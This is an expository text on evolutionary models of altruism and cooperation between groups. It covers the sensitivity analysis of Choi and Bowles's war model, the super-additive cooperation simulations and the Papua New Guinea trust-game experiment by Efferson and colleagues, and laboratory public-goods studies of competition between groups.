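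The number of deaths is also less informative than who replaces the dead. A rough calculation from the model's rules, using the F_ST formula for the differences between groups, gives between 3.1% and 3.7% killed per generation, close to the published 3.6%. About two-thirds of these deaths occur when members of a defeated group are killed after the battle. Choi and Bowles think that most real hostility consisted of occasional casualties, more like border clashes between chimpanzees. Ten such clashes could kill as many people as one conquest without any group replacing another, and we can't tell from an arrowhead in a skeleton who had children on the victim's land.

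Large groups may be less of an obstacle if victory brings personal rewards. Discover's *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* quotes a mathematical study in which winners gained territory and additional mates, and selection for attacking other groups and for fighting bravely could be substantial even in large groups. That model is closer to Choi and Bowles's version in which victorious fighters mate with the surviving losers than to the version behind their main results.

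### Varying one parameter at a time

The simplest sensitivity test changes one parameter and keeps all the others at their standard values. It needs few runs, and it makes each effect easy to explain. Its main weakness is that it misses how parameters can strengthen or cancel each other's effects. Starting from a group size of 26 and a migration rate of 25%, reducing group size to 10 raises F_ST by 0.07, and reducing migration to 5% raises it by 0.22. Making both changes together raises it by 0.43, which is more than the 0.29 obtained by adding the separate effects.

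The test can also miss a parameter's effect if it uses too few values. Had Choi and Bowles compared only a very low and a very high death rate among fighters, they might have found few war deaths at both and concluded that the parameter hardly mattered. Cooney found a similar reversal with punishment, which could lower the long-run average payoff before raising it. Three values are enough to detect one reversal if the middle value is near it, but five or more are safer.

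### Varying all of them together

A factorial test runs every combination of the chosen values. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, which models how shared suffering might make people sacrifice themselves for a group, tests three values for each of five parameters, or 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The parameters are the benefit and cost of collective action, group size, the weight of past experience and the share of groups that have suffered. The number of groups, the mutation rate and the size of mutations stay fixed. Migration is also fixed, because the program scatters all offspring at random among the 1,000 groups in every generation. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when people stay in the group where they were born.

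The computation needed for a factorial test grows quickly with the number of parameters. The war model has nine parameters with standard values, and testing three settings for each would give 19,683 combinations. Ten runs of 5,000 generations for each combination would total nearly a billion generations.

Random sampling takes less computation. The modeller sets a range for each parameter, draws perhaps a thousand combinations, and estimates from the results how much each parameter contributes alone and together with others. A common refinement, Latin hypercube sampling, divides every range into as many equal slices as there are samples and draws one value from each slice, so that the samples cover all parts of each individual range.

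Random sampling can miss a small range of conditions in which altruism succeeds. Suppose altruists win only if group size, migration and the cost of altruism are all in the most favourable tenth of their ranges. One combination in a thousand meets these conditions, and a thousand independent random samples would miss them all 37% of the time. If early humans lived under such conditions, the test would then wrongly suggest that altruism would have failed among them.

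The way the modeller chooses samples also affects how restrictive the conditions for altruism look. If altruism needs a migration rate below 5%, and the modeller samples evenly between 0.5% and 50%, it can succeed in about 9% of samples. If the modeller samples evenly on a logarithmic scale instead, so that 0.5% to 5% gets as many samples as 5% to 50%, it can succeed in half of them. The share of tested combinations in which altruism wins is therefore not the probability that it won in human history, which depends on how likely each combination was.

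### Changing the rules

None of these methods tests a structural assumption, such as the rule that the winners' offspring replace the losers. To test one, the modeller has to write a second version of the program and compare the two. Choi and Bowles did this when they let victorious fighters mate with the surviving losers. They also lowered the multiplier for deaths among the losers, so the two versions differed in two ways. But fewer deaths among the losers usually work against parochial altruists, so the lower multiplier can't explain why parochial altruists did better in the second version.

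A modeller can sometimes turn a choice between two rules into a parameter. Ispolatov and colleagues made each group's chance of being the next in the whole population to split proportional to e^(σP), where P is the group's payoff and σ measures how much payoffs count. At σ = 0, a group with a payoff of 1.5 and one with a payoff of 0.25 are equally likely to split. At σ = 1 the first is 3.5 times as likely, and at σ = 5 it is about 500 times as likely. A single series of runs with different values of σ can therefore cover everything from pure chance to nearly always choosing the group with the highest payoff.

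They also tested the order of events. In one version, a group splits first and then replaces a neighbour; in the other, a group dies first and a neighbour's offspring take its place. They found that choosing the neighbour by its payoff increased cooperation more than choosing the first group by its payoff, so varying only σ would have missed the more important choice.

Structural tests have no natural range to cover, so they can include only alternatives that somebody has thought of. They are most useful for the rules the explanation depends on. Cooper and Wallace concluded from their simulations that altruism needs groups that either stay isolated for several generations or form with similar members. In the war model, a quarter of the agents mix every generation and none choose similar companions, so conquest has to keep the groups different. The replacement rule therefore deserves more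 testing than the exact number of groups.

### What to report

A useful sensitivity report lists every parameter, including those that never changed, with its standard value, the range tested and the evidence for that range. A wide range doesn't make up for missing evidence. *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a simulation of how people came to share money fairly, varies the maximum group size from 20 to 100, along with mutation, dispersal and several other parameters. The values are meant to represent hunter-gatherers, but according to the paper they were chosen to illustrate possibilities. The results can therefore show that fair sharing could have come about this way, but not that it probably did.

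The report should also show the parameter values at which the main result disappears. For the war model, this could be a map with group size on one axis and migration on the other, showing the share of runs that end in the warlike state. Fog's maps do something like this for altruism. A reader who accepts the simulation but rejects Fog's view of early human life can use them to look up the outcome for other values. A reader could not do this with only a statement that the results were "robust".

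A surprising result needs its own checks, because without them a reader can't tell whether it comes from the proposed mechanism or from one convenient parameter setting. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, groups of social agents were more likely to survive if they started as a smaller fraction of all groups, because the asocial groups reproduced quickly while many groups were dying out. The paper also gives results for a smaller number of social groups and for a larger size at which groups split.

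The most informative further test of Choi and Bowles's model would jointly vary group size, migration, the baseline payoff and the share of the losers' places that goes to the winners' offspring. Group size and migration control how much groups differ, the baseline payoff controls how fast altruists become rarer within them, and the winners' share controls how much a victory changes the next generation. Setting that share to zero would make war purely destructive, and raising it in steps would show how much replacement of losers by winners parochial altruism needs to evolve. Archaeologists and geneticists could then look for evidence of that much replacement, which would test the model more directly than counting violent deaths.

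## Matching evolved strategies to an experiment in Papua New Guinea

Another way to test a simulation is to have people play the same game as its agents. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) studied why people cooperate with someone they don't expect to meet again. They evolved strategies for a game of giving and giving back, and compared them with the choices of 143 people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea who played it once.

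There are two well-known evolutionary explanations. The first is that our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again. They lost more by cheating a future partner than by being nice to a passing stranger, so people evolved to treat any new acquaintance from their own group as a long-term partner. The second is that groups with many cooperators beat groups with few. Both predict that people will be generous towards their own group and selfish towards others. Efferson and colleagues conclude that neither mechanism works reliably alone, but that the two often work in combination.

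### The game and its strategies

Each player starts with 1 unit. The first mover gives the second any part of it, x, and the gift doubles on the way. The second mover sees the gift and gives back any part of their own unit, y, which also doubles. The payoffs are:

First mover: 1 − x + 2y

Second mover: 1 − y + 2x

Each player ends up with 2 if both give everything, and keeps 1 if both give nothing. In a single game, a selfish second mover gives nothing, and a selfish first mover who expects this also gives nothing.

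A simulated agent has an opening transfer, which it uses if it moves first in the first game, and a response rule for every later move. The rule depends only on the partner's latest transfer. Here are four invented examples, where x is that transfer:

| Type of response | Example | Two such agents, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | x | 0.8, 0.8, and so on forever |
| Escalating | 0.2 + 0.8x | 0.84, 0.87, rising towards 1 |
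| De-escalating | 0.8x | 0.64, 0.51, falling towards 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2 + 0.6x | 0.68, 0.61, settling at 0.5 |

An agent with ambiguous reciprocity gives more than it received if it received little, and less if it received a lot. The genetic code determines whether such agents can exist. In the two-dimensional version, one number sets the opening transfer and another sets the whole response line, which can escalate or de-escalate but not both. The three-dimensional version has separate numbers for the two ends of the line, which are the responses to nothing and to a full transfer. Ambiguous strategies then arise easily, for example when a mutation lowers the upper end of an escalator's line. A fourth dimension allows curved responses.

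### Three scenarios and 936 combinations

Each population has 40 groups of 24 agents and evolves under one of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Games within the group | Games with another group | Contests between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interactions | 100 with the same partner | None | No |
| Group competition | One | One | Yes |
| Joint | 100 with the same partner | One | Yes |

In the second and third scenarios, agents have separate strategies for their own group and for outsiders. In the first scenario, agents never meet outsiders, so Efferson and colleagues ran another version with single games and used its strategies to predict how people treat outsiders. This choice follows the idea that dealing with outsiders doesn't trigger the psychology of long-term relationships.

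The program pairs the groups for possible contests. A contest is fairly unlikely, and less likely the more alike the two groups are. The group with more resources is more likely to win, and the winner's descendants replace the loser. A contest can represent war, competition over a resource, or one culture displacing another. Choi and Bowles's fighters need a gene for risking their lives, but the agents in this model don't, so it is about generosity within groups and is of little use for studying willingness to fight.

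Efferson and colleagues varied six other features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of a strategy | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Order of life events | Migration before or after the games |
| Groups that move to a new place each generation | 0, 20 or 40 |
| Weight of resources in deciding contests (λ) | 0, 10, 25 or 100 |
| Migrants per group of 24 | 8 or 16 |
| Starting population | Perfect reciprocators who open with everything, selfish agents, or random strategies |

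The order of events controls the cancellation effect among individuals, and the movement of groups controls it among groups. The study simulated 50 populations for each of the 936 combinations of scenarios and features, or 46,800 in total, far more than in most models of group selection.

### How ambiguous reciprocity undoes cooperation

Repeated interactions alone produced lasting cooperation under a wide range of conditions when strategies were two-dimensional. With three or four dimensions, cooperative strategies often spread but never lasted. Playing 1,000 games instead of 100, or quadrupling the transfers instead of doubling them, made almost no difference. Reducing migration to nearly zero helped only a little.

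The collapse begins after agents with high opening transfers and escalating responses take over and everyone gives nearly everything from the first move. This leaves hardly any room to escalate, so strong and weak escalators behave alike and their response rules drift by chance, even though they differ in how well they resist invaders.

The payoffs suggest when an escalator becomes too forgiving. Suppose it responds to x with e + (1 − e)x. A partner who always gives it 0.1 less saves 0.1, but the escalator then gives 0.1 × (1 − e) less, and the partner loses twice that amount. Giving less is therefore profitable if e is greater than ½. While there is still room to escalate, selection should favour stronger escalation up to about e = ½, where drift can easily carry the population past it. This agrees with the finding that the equilibrium degree of escalation often resists ambiguous strategies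 but is extremely close to degrees that don't.

Take an escalator with e = 0.6, an ambiguous mutant that differs only in its response to a full transfer, and a de-escalator. Once their transfers settle down, they earn these amounts per game:

| | Against the escalator | Against the ambiguous agent | Against the de-escalator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator (0.6 + 0.4x) | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Ambiguous agent (0.6 + 0.2x) | 2.04 | 1.75 | 0.87 |
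| De-escalator (0.4x) | 2.14 | 2.04 | 1.00 |

The ambiguous agent earns more than the escalator with any partner, so it takes over. The de-escalator earns more than either and replaces the ambiguous agent, although a population of de-escalators earns only 1 per game. If the escalator had e = 0.4, a mutant that also gave only 0.8 in response to a full transfer would earn 1.95 against it and fail to spread.

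A de-escalator could also invade the escalators directly, but only a large mutation would produce one. In the two-dimensional code, small mutations of a strong escalator produce only other escalators, which still give each other everything. The third dimension adds a path of small mutations, each of which is advantageous. Ambiguous agents therefore allow de-escalators to invade, much as unconditional cooperators allow defectors to invade a population of tit-for-tat players.

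Efferson and colleagues found no equilibrium in which ambiguous strategies were common, so they don't expect many people to use them. They argue that this is no reason to leave such strategies out of a model, because leaving them out assumes that no genome could encode them and no mind could think of them. It's a good argument, and it applies to many models whose authors never tried a larger code.

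In some models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, occasional mistakes protect cooperation by revealing differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike. Efferson and colleagues therefore repeated the whole study with agents whose transfers varied randomly around the intended amount. The results hardly changed with three and four dimensions, but with two dimensions, mistakes slowed the spread of cooperative strategies so much that repetition alone no longer supported cooperation over long runs.

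### Why contests alone usually fail

With group competition alone, the number of dimensions made no difference. Cooperation evolved within groups only if three conditions held together: just 8 of the 24 members migrated, they migrated before the games, and resources had the greatest weight in deciding contests (λ = 100). Otherwise, agents evolved to give little to anyone.

Whether agents migrate before or after the games matters because they carry their earnings with them. A cooperator who arrives before the games helps make its new group richer. One who arrives afterwards brings only what it earned elsewhere, which is less than a selfish member of its old group would bring. Contests therefore reward groups less for having cooperators when migration follows the games.

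Migration also keeps the groups very similar. For an unselected gene in groups of 24, the formula from the previous section gives an F_ST of 0.03 with 8 migrants and 0.005 with 16. A unit given away is worth two to the recipient, so simple altruism would need an F_ST above ½ to evolve.

### Why the combination works

In the joint scenario, cooperation within groups often evolved where neither repetition nor contests could produce it alone. Efferson and colleagues measure cooperation by the average surplus per game, which is 0 if nobody gives and 1 if everyone gives everything. They call cooperation super-additive if the joint surplus exceeds the sum of the surpluses each mechanism produces alone. For instance, if repetition alone produced a surplus of 0.05 and contests alone 0.10, a joint surplus above 0.15 would be super-additive.

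For three-dimensional strategies, the super-additive gains were large in three of the four combinations of migration rate and life cycle, at least when resources counted for enough in contests. The exception was 16 migrants with migration after the games, where most of a group's gains leave before a contest. Some gains remained very large even when groups never moved and winners therefore often faced their own descendants.

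One comparison, run with high migration and the strongest cancellation effects, deliberately favoured the single mechanisms. The two single-mechanism scenarios started with perfect reciprocators, while the joint scenario started with selfish agents. Cooperation still ended up low in both single-mechanism scenarios and high in the joint one. Efferson and colleagues report that the starting population generally made no meaningful difference, which is reassuring because it can decide the outcome of a short run in the war model.

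Efferson and colleagues explain the combination as a choice between equilibria. Repetition makes a cooperative state possible but fragile, and contests favour the groups that are still in it. The payoffs above show why weak group selection might be enough. In a single game with a partner who gives everything regardless, a selfish agent earns 3 and a cooperator earns 2. In repeated games, the ambiguous mutant earns 2.04 instead of 2.00. Contests therefore have to offset an advantage of 2% instead of 50%, while a group taken over by the mutant's descendants loses an eighth of its resources. Punishment helped group selection similarly in Boyd's simulation, by making the disadvantage within groups very small.

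Differences between groups accounted for only 4–7% of the variation in strategies, close to what chance and migration would produce without selection. If F_ST counts each agent's resemblance to itself, as it did with the Price equation, the values for an unselected gene are 4.7% and 7.3%. On the same measure, assigning agents to groups at random would alone give 4.2%. So the joint scenario doesn't require groups that differ unusually in their strategies.

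The same agents evolved low opening transfers and de-escalating responses towards outsiders. Selection explains the low opening transfers, but the response rule is partly due to chance. Outsiders rarely give much, so an agent's response to a large gift from one hardly affects its fitness, and that response drifts to intermediate values.

### The experiment

The players came from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two horticultural groups living about 30 km apart. The groups knew of each other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Helen Bernhard, who had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the local language, organised and ran the experiment. Efferson and colleagues chose the region because state institutions have relatively little influence there, so people's behaviour is less likely to reflect courts and enforceable contracts.

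Each player received 5 kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour. The first mover could send any whole number of kina from 0 to 5, and the experimenter doubled the amount sent. Before learning this amount, the second mover stated how much they would return for each of the six possible transfers, which gave a full response rule for every second mover. The experimenter then applied the response to the actual transfer and doubled the amount returned. Players knew which group their partner belonged to but not who the partner was.

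The experiment had four treatments, one for each combination of the two players' groups. Of the 73 first movers, 36 had a partner from their own group and 37 had an outsider. Of the 70 second movers, 36 had a partner from their own group and 34 had an outsider.

First movers sent much more to their own group, with an odds ratio of 6.3 (P = 0.0002). For example, if 30% of them sent more than a certain amount to outsiders, this ratio would mean that 73% sent more than that amount to their own group. Second movers returned more when they received more, whichever group the first mover came from. They also returned more to their own group at every level, with an odds ratio of 4.7. On average they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with outsiders. The table compares this with the usual prediction of each scenario:

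| | Opening to own group | Response to own group | Opening to outsiders | Response to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interactions | Low | De-escalating | Low | De-escalating |
| Group competition | Low | De-escalating | Low | De-escalating |
| Joint | High | Escalating | Low | De-escalating |
| Players in Papua New Guinea | High | Escalating | Low | De-escalating |

The last entry is approximate. A few second movers returned something to outsiders who had sent nothing, so the average response to outsiders was strictly ambiguous, though very close to de-escalation. An average can also show a pattern that few individuals follow. For example, if half the second movers matched every transfer and the other half always returned everything, the average would look like moderate escalation.

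### From a matching pattern to an evolutionary history

*Super-Additive Cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, described the results as "only consistent with" motives that evolved under both mechanisms together. The published article says the results "suggest" such motives. The weaker wording is better, because all three scenarios predict low opening moves and de-escalation towards outsiders. Their predictions differ only for behaviour towards the players' own group, where the single-mechanism scenarios fail because they usually predict almost no cooperation. Any theory that predicts cooperation within groups and less of it between them would fit the results about as well as the joint scenario.

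Either mechanism alone can also produce the full pattern under some of the study's own assumptions. Group competition does so when its three conditions hold, and repeated interactions do so when individuals make no mistakes and strategies have only two dimensions. Efferson and colleagues rightly regard these cases as fragile, but how much that counts against group competition depends partly on the migration rates they tested. Even the lower rate, 33% (8 of 24), is higher than the 25% in Choi and Bowles's model. At 25%, F_ST for an unselected gene would be 0.05 instead of 0.03, and group competition alone might succeed more often.

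A concern for fairness could explain much of the same behaviour. A second mover who wants both players to end up with the same amount returns exactly what they received (y = x). If half the second movers did this with outsiders and the rest returned nothing, the average response would be 0.5x, which is de-escalation. With their own group, some players might be more generous than fairness requires, and the average response would then escalate.

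A motive for fairness could have evolved under the joint scenario. But Efferson and colleagues note that either an aversion to inequality or a psychology of learning and enforcing norms can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a single game. Competition between groups could then favour cooperative norms much as it favours escalating reciprocity here. This history would involve group competition but wouldn't need repeated interactions to support cooperation, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the joint scenario.

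First movers may also have sent more to their own group because they trusted it more. Even a selfish first mover profits from sending another kina if the second mover sends back more than half a kina in response, because the returned amount is doubled. If first movers expected their own group to be more generous, as it was, sending it a large amount would have been profitable. Beliefs about cooperation matter elsewhere too. *Replication Data for: Homo cooperans* (2026) describes a cooperation experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two-thirds cooperated, and their decisions depended significantly on beliefs about cooperation and on norms about what people ought to do. Asking the first movers in Papua New Guinea what they expected to get back would have helped to separate trust from generosity.

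### Can repetition work alone after all?

Later work on other games suggests that Efferson and colleagues' conclusion, that repeated interactions can't explain even repeated cooperation, is too broad. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that repetition alone was enough for cooperation when players could only cooperate or defect. In populations of 1,000, where each agent had a 1% chance per update of switching to a random strategy, agents who remembered one round reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. With 100 agents and a 0.01% chance, payoffs stayed low in many of the games.

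Nowak attributes the effect of population size to diversity. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a mixture of strategies that slows the drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation. With enough agents, cooperation evolved even when it cost 99.7% of the benefit it produced.

The populations in the Papua New Guinea model are almost as large, at 960 agents, but they are divided into small groups, and their agents can cooperate to different degrees. Nowak's result also depends on which mutants appear. A mutated gene was set to the lowest possible chance of cooperating a third of the time, and to the highest another third of the time. When Nowak made all values equally likely, few games reached the maximum payoff. Running the graded game in much larger populations, with more mutation and more extreme mutants, would show whether ambiguous reciprocity still destroys cooperation.

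Graded cooperation doesn't always collapse without contests either. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) gave players a third option between full cooperation and defection. Players who chose it gave up 0.5 and their partner gained 2, while full cooperators gave up 1 and their partner gained between 2.2 and 4. In a single population of 100, strategies that settled on the middle option were the most common when full cooperation gave little extra, and fully cooperative strategies were the most common when it gave more. In most of these games, the middle option gave the partner more per unit given up than full cooperation did. In the Papua New Guinea game every unit doubles, so partial cooperation has no such advantage. A model with only three options also leaves out the small changes in generosity through which ambiguous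 strategies invade.

Researchers also disagree about how common reciprocity is in other animals. Efferson and colleagues cite the rarity of reciprocal altruism in animal societies as a further sign that repeated interaction is a weak mechanism for the evolution of cooperation. Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025) list worms, fishes, birds and many mammals that match each other's cooperation, for example when inspecting a predator together. These examples weaken the claim that reciprocity is rare, but they give less support to the idea that repeated interaction is enough for cooperation to evolve, because matching is easier to observe than the evolutionary process behind it.

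*Super-additive Cooperation* has also inspired a study without evolving agents. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) compares language models under repeated interaction, group competition and both, focusing on cooperation in first encounters. Such a study can test whether the two conditions reinforce each other in existing agents, but it provides little evidence about human evolution, since language models learn from what people have written.

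### What one region can show

The experiment is better evidence of how people behave than of how that behaviour originated. The Ngenika and Perepka treated their own group more generously even though their partners were anonymous and the two groups had no remembered quarrel. The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But with two groups from one region, the experiment can't show that people everywhere escalate with their own group and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues leave that question to future research.

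The experiment also cannot show whether the players' behaviour reflects an ancient disposition or something they learned growing up. The Western Highlands suit the study because daily life there depends on group membership and reciprocity, but this also gives people ample opportunity to learn that neighbours return favours and outsiders may not. Small societies in New Guinea also fought and replaced each other until recently. The two conditions of the joint scenario may therefore have shaped local customs within the last few centuries, whatever happened in the distant past.

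Evidence from the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, shows that reciprocity can vary with present conditions. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) reports how people shared resources and how they played two experimental games. Cooperation varied greatly between camps, and people shared more reciprocally in camps with more stable membership. A fixed tendency to treat every group member as a long-term partner would not predict these differences, though the Agta may have an evolved ability to adjust to how stable their camp is.

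Repeating the Papua New Guinea game in camps with stable and unstable membership would be a useful test. If people escalated with their own group only in the stable camps, their present circumstances would explain much of the pattern. If they escalated equally in both, even though people in the unstable camps seldom met the same partner again, the case for an inherited disposition would be stronger.

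## Checking the models against how people behave

The Papua New Guinea experiment compared people's choices with the strategies that evolved in one model. Some studies test the assumptions behind such models, for example that altruism and parochialism are separate traits. Others have groups of students compete for money to see whether they cooperate more.

### Are altruism and parochialism separate?

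In their model of war, Choi and Bowles gave altruism and parochialism one gene each. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Robert Böhm, Luke Glowacki and two colleagues used five studies with 1,121 participants to check whether people's preferences divide the same way. They report that most scholars now find the genetic reading of the model implausible, so they tested the model as a description of preferences that change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

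Participants made six choices about how to divide money between themselves and an unknown member of their own group, which measured altruism. They made six more about how to divide money between a member of their own group and a member of a rival group, with nothing for themselves, which measured parochialism. Earlier studies had inferred parochialism by comparing how much people gave up for insiders and for outsiders. That method fails with selfish people, who give nothing to either and so look impartial whatever they think of outsiders.

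The two traits turned out to be separable but, in most samples, not independent. In the German and American samples, altruism and tolerance had correlations of between 0.43 and 0.62, so each accounted for roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in the other. Among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia, the correlation was practically zero. Where there was a correlation, the more altruistic people were the more tolerant ones. These are the shares of the four main types in all five studies combined:

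| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 43% |
| Non-altruist | 29% | 8% |

In the war model, tolerant non-altruists are the most common type in peacetime and parochial altruists are the most common in wartime. In the table, the other two types make up 72% of the total. The samples don't represent any one population, and favouring your own side when dividing money is a much milder form of parochialism than refusing to live in peace. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that altruism and parochialism usually go together.

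### Who pays to harm a rival group

Böhm and colleagues next tested whether both traits predict hostile behaviour. They put 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce rivalry, into groups of three. Each fan could keep some money or pay it into a pool that benefited their own group and took money from three fans of the other club. Fans who were more altruistic paid in more, and so did those who were more parochial. Each trait improved the prediction, but the two traits, age and gender together explained only 12% of the variation in payments.

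A similar game with 425 supporters of the two main American parties added a third option, helping one's own group without harming the other. Altruism and parochialism again both predicted payments that harmed the rivals, but even combined with age and gender, they explained only 4% of the variation. Altruism's effect on the harmless payments was about four times as large as its effect on the harmful ones.

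This result is relevant to Choi and Bowles's model, in which a single gene makes altruists both share with their group and fight for it. When people could do one without the other, altruism was associated mostly with sharing. This supports the suspicion that war could select for brave fighters without making people much more generous toward their own group.

### Does conflict change people's preferences?

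If the war model describes changes in preferences, people exposed to conflict should become more altruistic and more parochial. The Nyangatom live near Ethiopia's borders with Kenya and South Sudan and often have deadly fights with neighbouring peoples. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 people from the border area with 50 who lived several days' walk from any other group. In the border area, 54% had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior.

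The people near the border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom but no more parochial. There was little room for a difference in parochialism, because 100 of the 111 participants fell into the same category of mild parochialism. The altruism may have been higher because fighting makes people more willing to help their group, or because the people most willing to help are the ones who live near the border and join the fighting.

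In the last study, 236 Americans answered questions about five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims, or men and women. Each participant then made the money choices for the pairs they thought were most and least in conflict. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, and their altruism hardly changed.

The difference was small, but a gene that makes its carrier equally hostile to all outsiders can't produce it. A gene for a conditional rule could, for instance by making agents hostile only to groups that had attacked them. A population with such a gene could be at war with one neighbour and at peace with another, whereas Choi and Bowles's agents have the same attitude towards every group they meet.

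### Competing groups in the laboratory

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tried to reproduce the effect of group extinction with 168 students in Valencia. The students played in groups of four and received 50 units per round. Each unit contributed paid half a unit to every group member, including the contributor, so it cost the contributor half a unit and earned the other three 1.5 units in total.

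In the main treatment, the students knew from the start that the third of groups with the lowest earnings after ten rounds would have to sit out the next ten. Members of those groups would still receive their 50 units per round but could no longer play. In the second half, the remaining players faced no further threat. The average contributions were:

| Treatment | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
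| No competition | 35% | 25% |
| Ranking the groups without removing any | 42% | 35% |
| Removing the lowest-earning individuals | 36% | 23% |
| Removing the lowest-earning groups | 92% | 62% |

The threat to the group had a very large effect on contributions, and neither ranking nor a threat to individuals matched it. But it is misleading to call this an effect of group selection, because contributions were above 80% in each of the first ten rounds, before the least successful groups left. Selection could have affected only the later rounds, when contributions fell from 85% to 28%. By the last round, contributions in the surviving groups did not differ significantly from those in the other treatments.

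A rough calculation shows that even a selfish player might have contributed. Average earnings per round are 50 units plus the average contribution, so a player who expected survivors to keep contributing 85% would value survival at 42.5 units per round, or 425 in total. If everyone else contributes 92%, a group with one free-rider will almost certainly come last of three, while a group without one has a two-in-three chance of surviving. Contributing like the others is therefore worth about 283 units and costs about 230. Eckel and colleagues did not ask the players what they expected, so nobody knows how many reasoned this way.

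In Valencia, the same students changed their behaviour as soon as the rules changed, and most of them went back to their earlier behaviour when the threat was gone. Group selection can also raise average cooperation, but it requires inheritance and many rounds of replacement. A closer test of group selection would have new players adopt the strategies of surviving groups, repeat this several times and then end the competition. If the later players went on cooperating, selection would have had a lasting effect.

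The students' quick response could be a product of evolution, since a tendency to pull together under threat would have been useful to early humans. But people can also work out that a threatened group needs their help, or learn this from sport and school, so the response alone is weak evidence of where it came from.

### When contributing is free, and when it is wasteful

In other experiments, the prize came directly from the rival group. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 Finnish students play a public goods game in which each unit contributed again cost the contributor half a unit. In the competitive version, they paired the groups and made the poorer group pay the richer one twice the difference in their totals. Contributing then cost nothing, because the contributor's share of the extra winnings or avoided losses offset the half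 unit.

Average earnings over ten rounds rose from 251 to 333 units, which means average contributions rose from about 26% to 67%. Since contributing had become free, we can't infer much from this increase about altruism in the sense of personal sacrifice. Players' feelings are more suggestive: under competition, they reported more anger at free-riders and slightly more guilt when they had earned more than their teammates. The groups changed every round and nobody could punish anyone, so these feelings had no practical use in the game.

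In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) describe a pilot experiment they ran online with Dutch students. It repeated an earlier study by Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef, but with groups of six instead of three. Each student could keep €2 or give it up to earn €0.60 for every member of the group, including themselves. In two versions without a rival group, 38% and 36% contributed. When the money came out of a rival group's share of a bonus, 70% did. Incentives can't explain the difference, because contributing cost each student €1.40 with or without a rival.

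The three experiments differ in what a contribution does. The table shows the immediate effects of contributing one unit of money when groups compete:

| | Contributor | Teammates in total | Rivals in total | Contributions without and with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckel and colleagues | −0.50 | +1.50 | 0 | 35% and 92% |
| Puurtinen and Mappes | 0 | +3.00 | −2.00 | 26% and 67% |
| Rebers and Koopmans | −0.70 | +1.50 | −1.80 | 36–38% and 70% |

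In the Dutch experiment, each player ended up with €3.60 if everyone on both sides contributed to the competition and €5.60 if nobody did. The rivalry made people more willing to pay for their group, even though this reduced the two groups' combined earnings. This result is closer to parochial altruism than the other two, though each condition had only about 30 participants.

The effect was weaker in the main experiment, where players could later spend money to punish members of their own group. Contribution rates were 40% and 43% without a rival group and 53% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players did spend more on punishing free-riders when there was a rival group, an average of €0.39 compared with €0.17, but no more on punishing cooperators. Cultural group selection predicts this pattern. But Rebers and Koopmans acknowledge that theories based on individual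 selection can predict it too, and that data like theirs can't distinguish between the two kinds of theory.

### The strategies people use in repeated games

Axelrod's genetic algorithm mostly produced strategies that resembled tit for tat. In a 2019 study, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had people specify complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most people chose one of three: always defect, tit for tat, or grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

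Evolved and human strategies thus share reciprocity, but they match only loosely. In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, Arnold (2013) points out that grim, not tit for tat, wins when the competitors are the 26 different automata with at most two states. Simulations can therefore support either strategy, depending on the encoding. Both are also among the simplest strategies to think of, so people may choose them without having evolved to do so. The probabilistic player that Iliopoulos and colleagues evolved, which continues to exploit a tolerant partner some of the time, matches none of the three.

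It would be more informative to test whether a model predicts how people's strategies change with the game. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). If a game lasts n rounds on average, and everyone plays either grim or always defect, grim earns more once its share of the population exceeds

1 / (2n − 3)

With an average of 2.5 rounds, at least half the population has to play grim for the strategy to do as well as always defecting. The threshold falls to 20% with 4 rounds and about 6% with 10. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people's choices also vary systematically with the parameters of the game. A simulation that predicted how much those choices change would have much better support than one that only showed that reciprocity can evolve.

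People also respond strongly to what they can find out about a partner. *Explaining Altruism*, Arnold's 2008 book on the limits of such simulations, describes an experiment by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels that imitates online trading. A buyer decides whether to send money, and the seller then decides whether to ship the goods. If the buyer sends nothing, each ends with 35 points. If the buyer sends money and the seller ships, each ends with 50, but if the seller doesn't ship, the buyer ends with 0 and the seller with 70. Buyers therefore gain on average only if more than 70% of sellers are honest.

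| Trading partners | Buyers who bought | Sellers who shipped |
|---|---|---|
| New partner each time, no information | 37% | 39% |
| New partner each time, seller's record visible | 56% | 73% |
| Same partner throughout | 83% | 87% |

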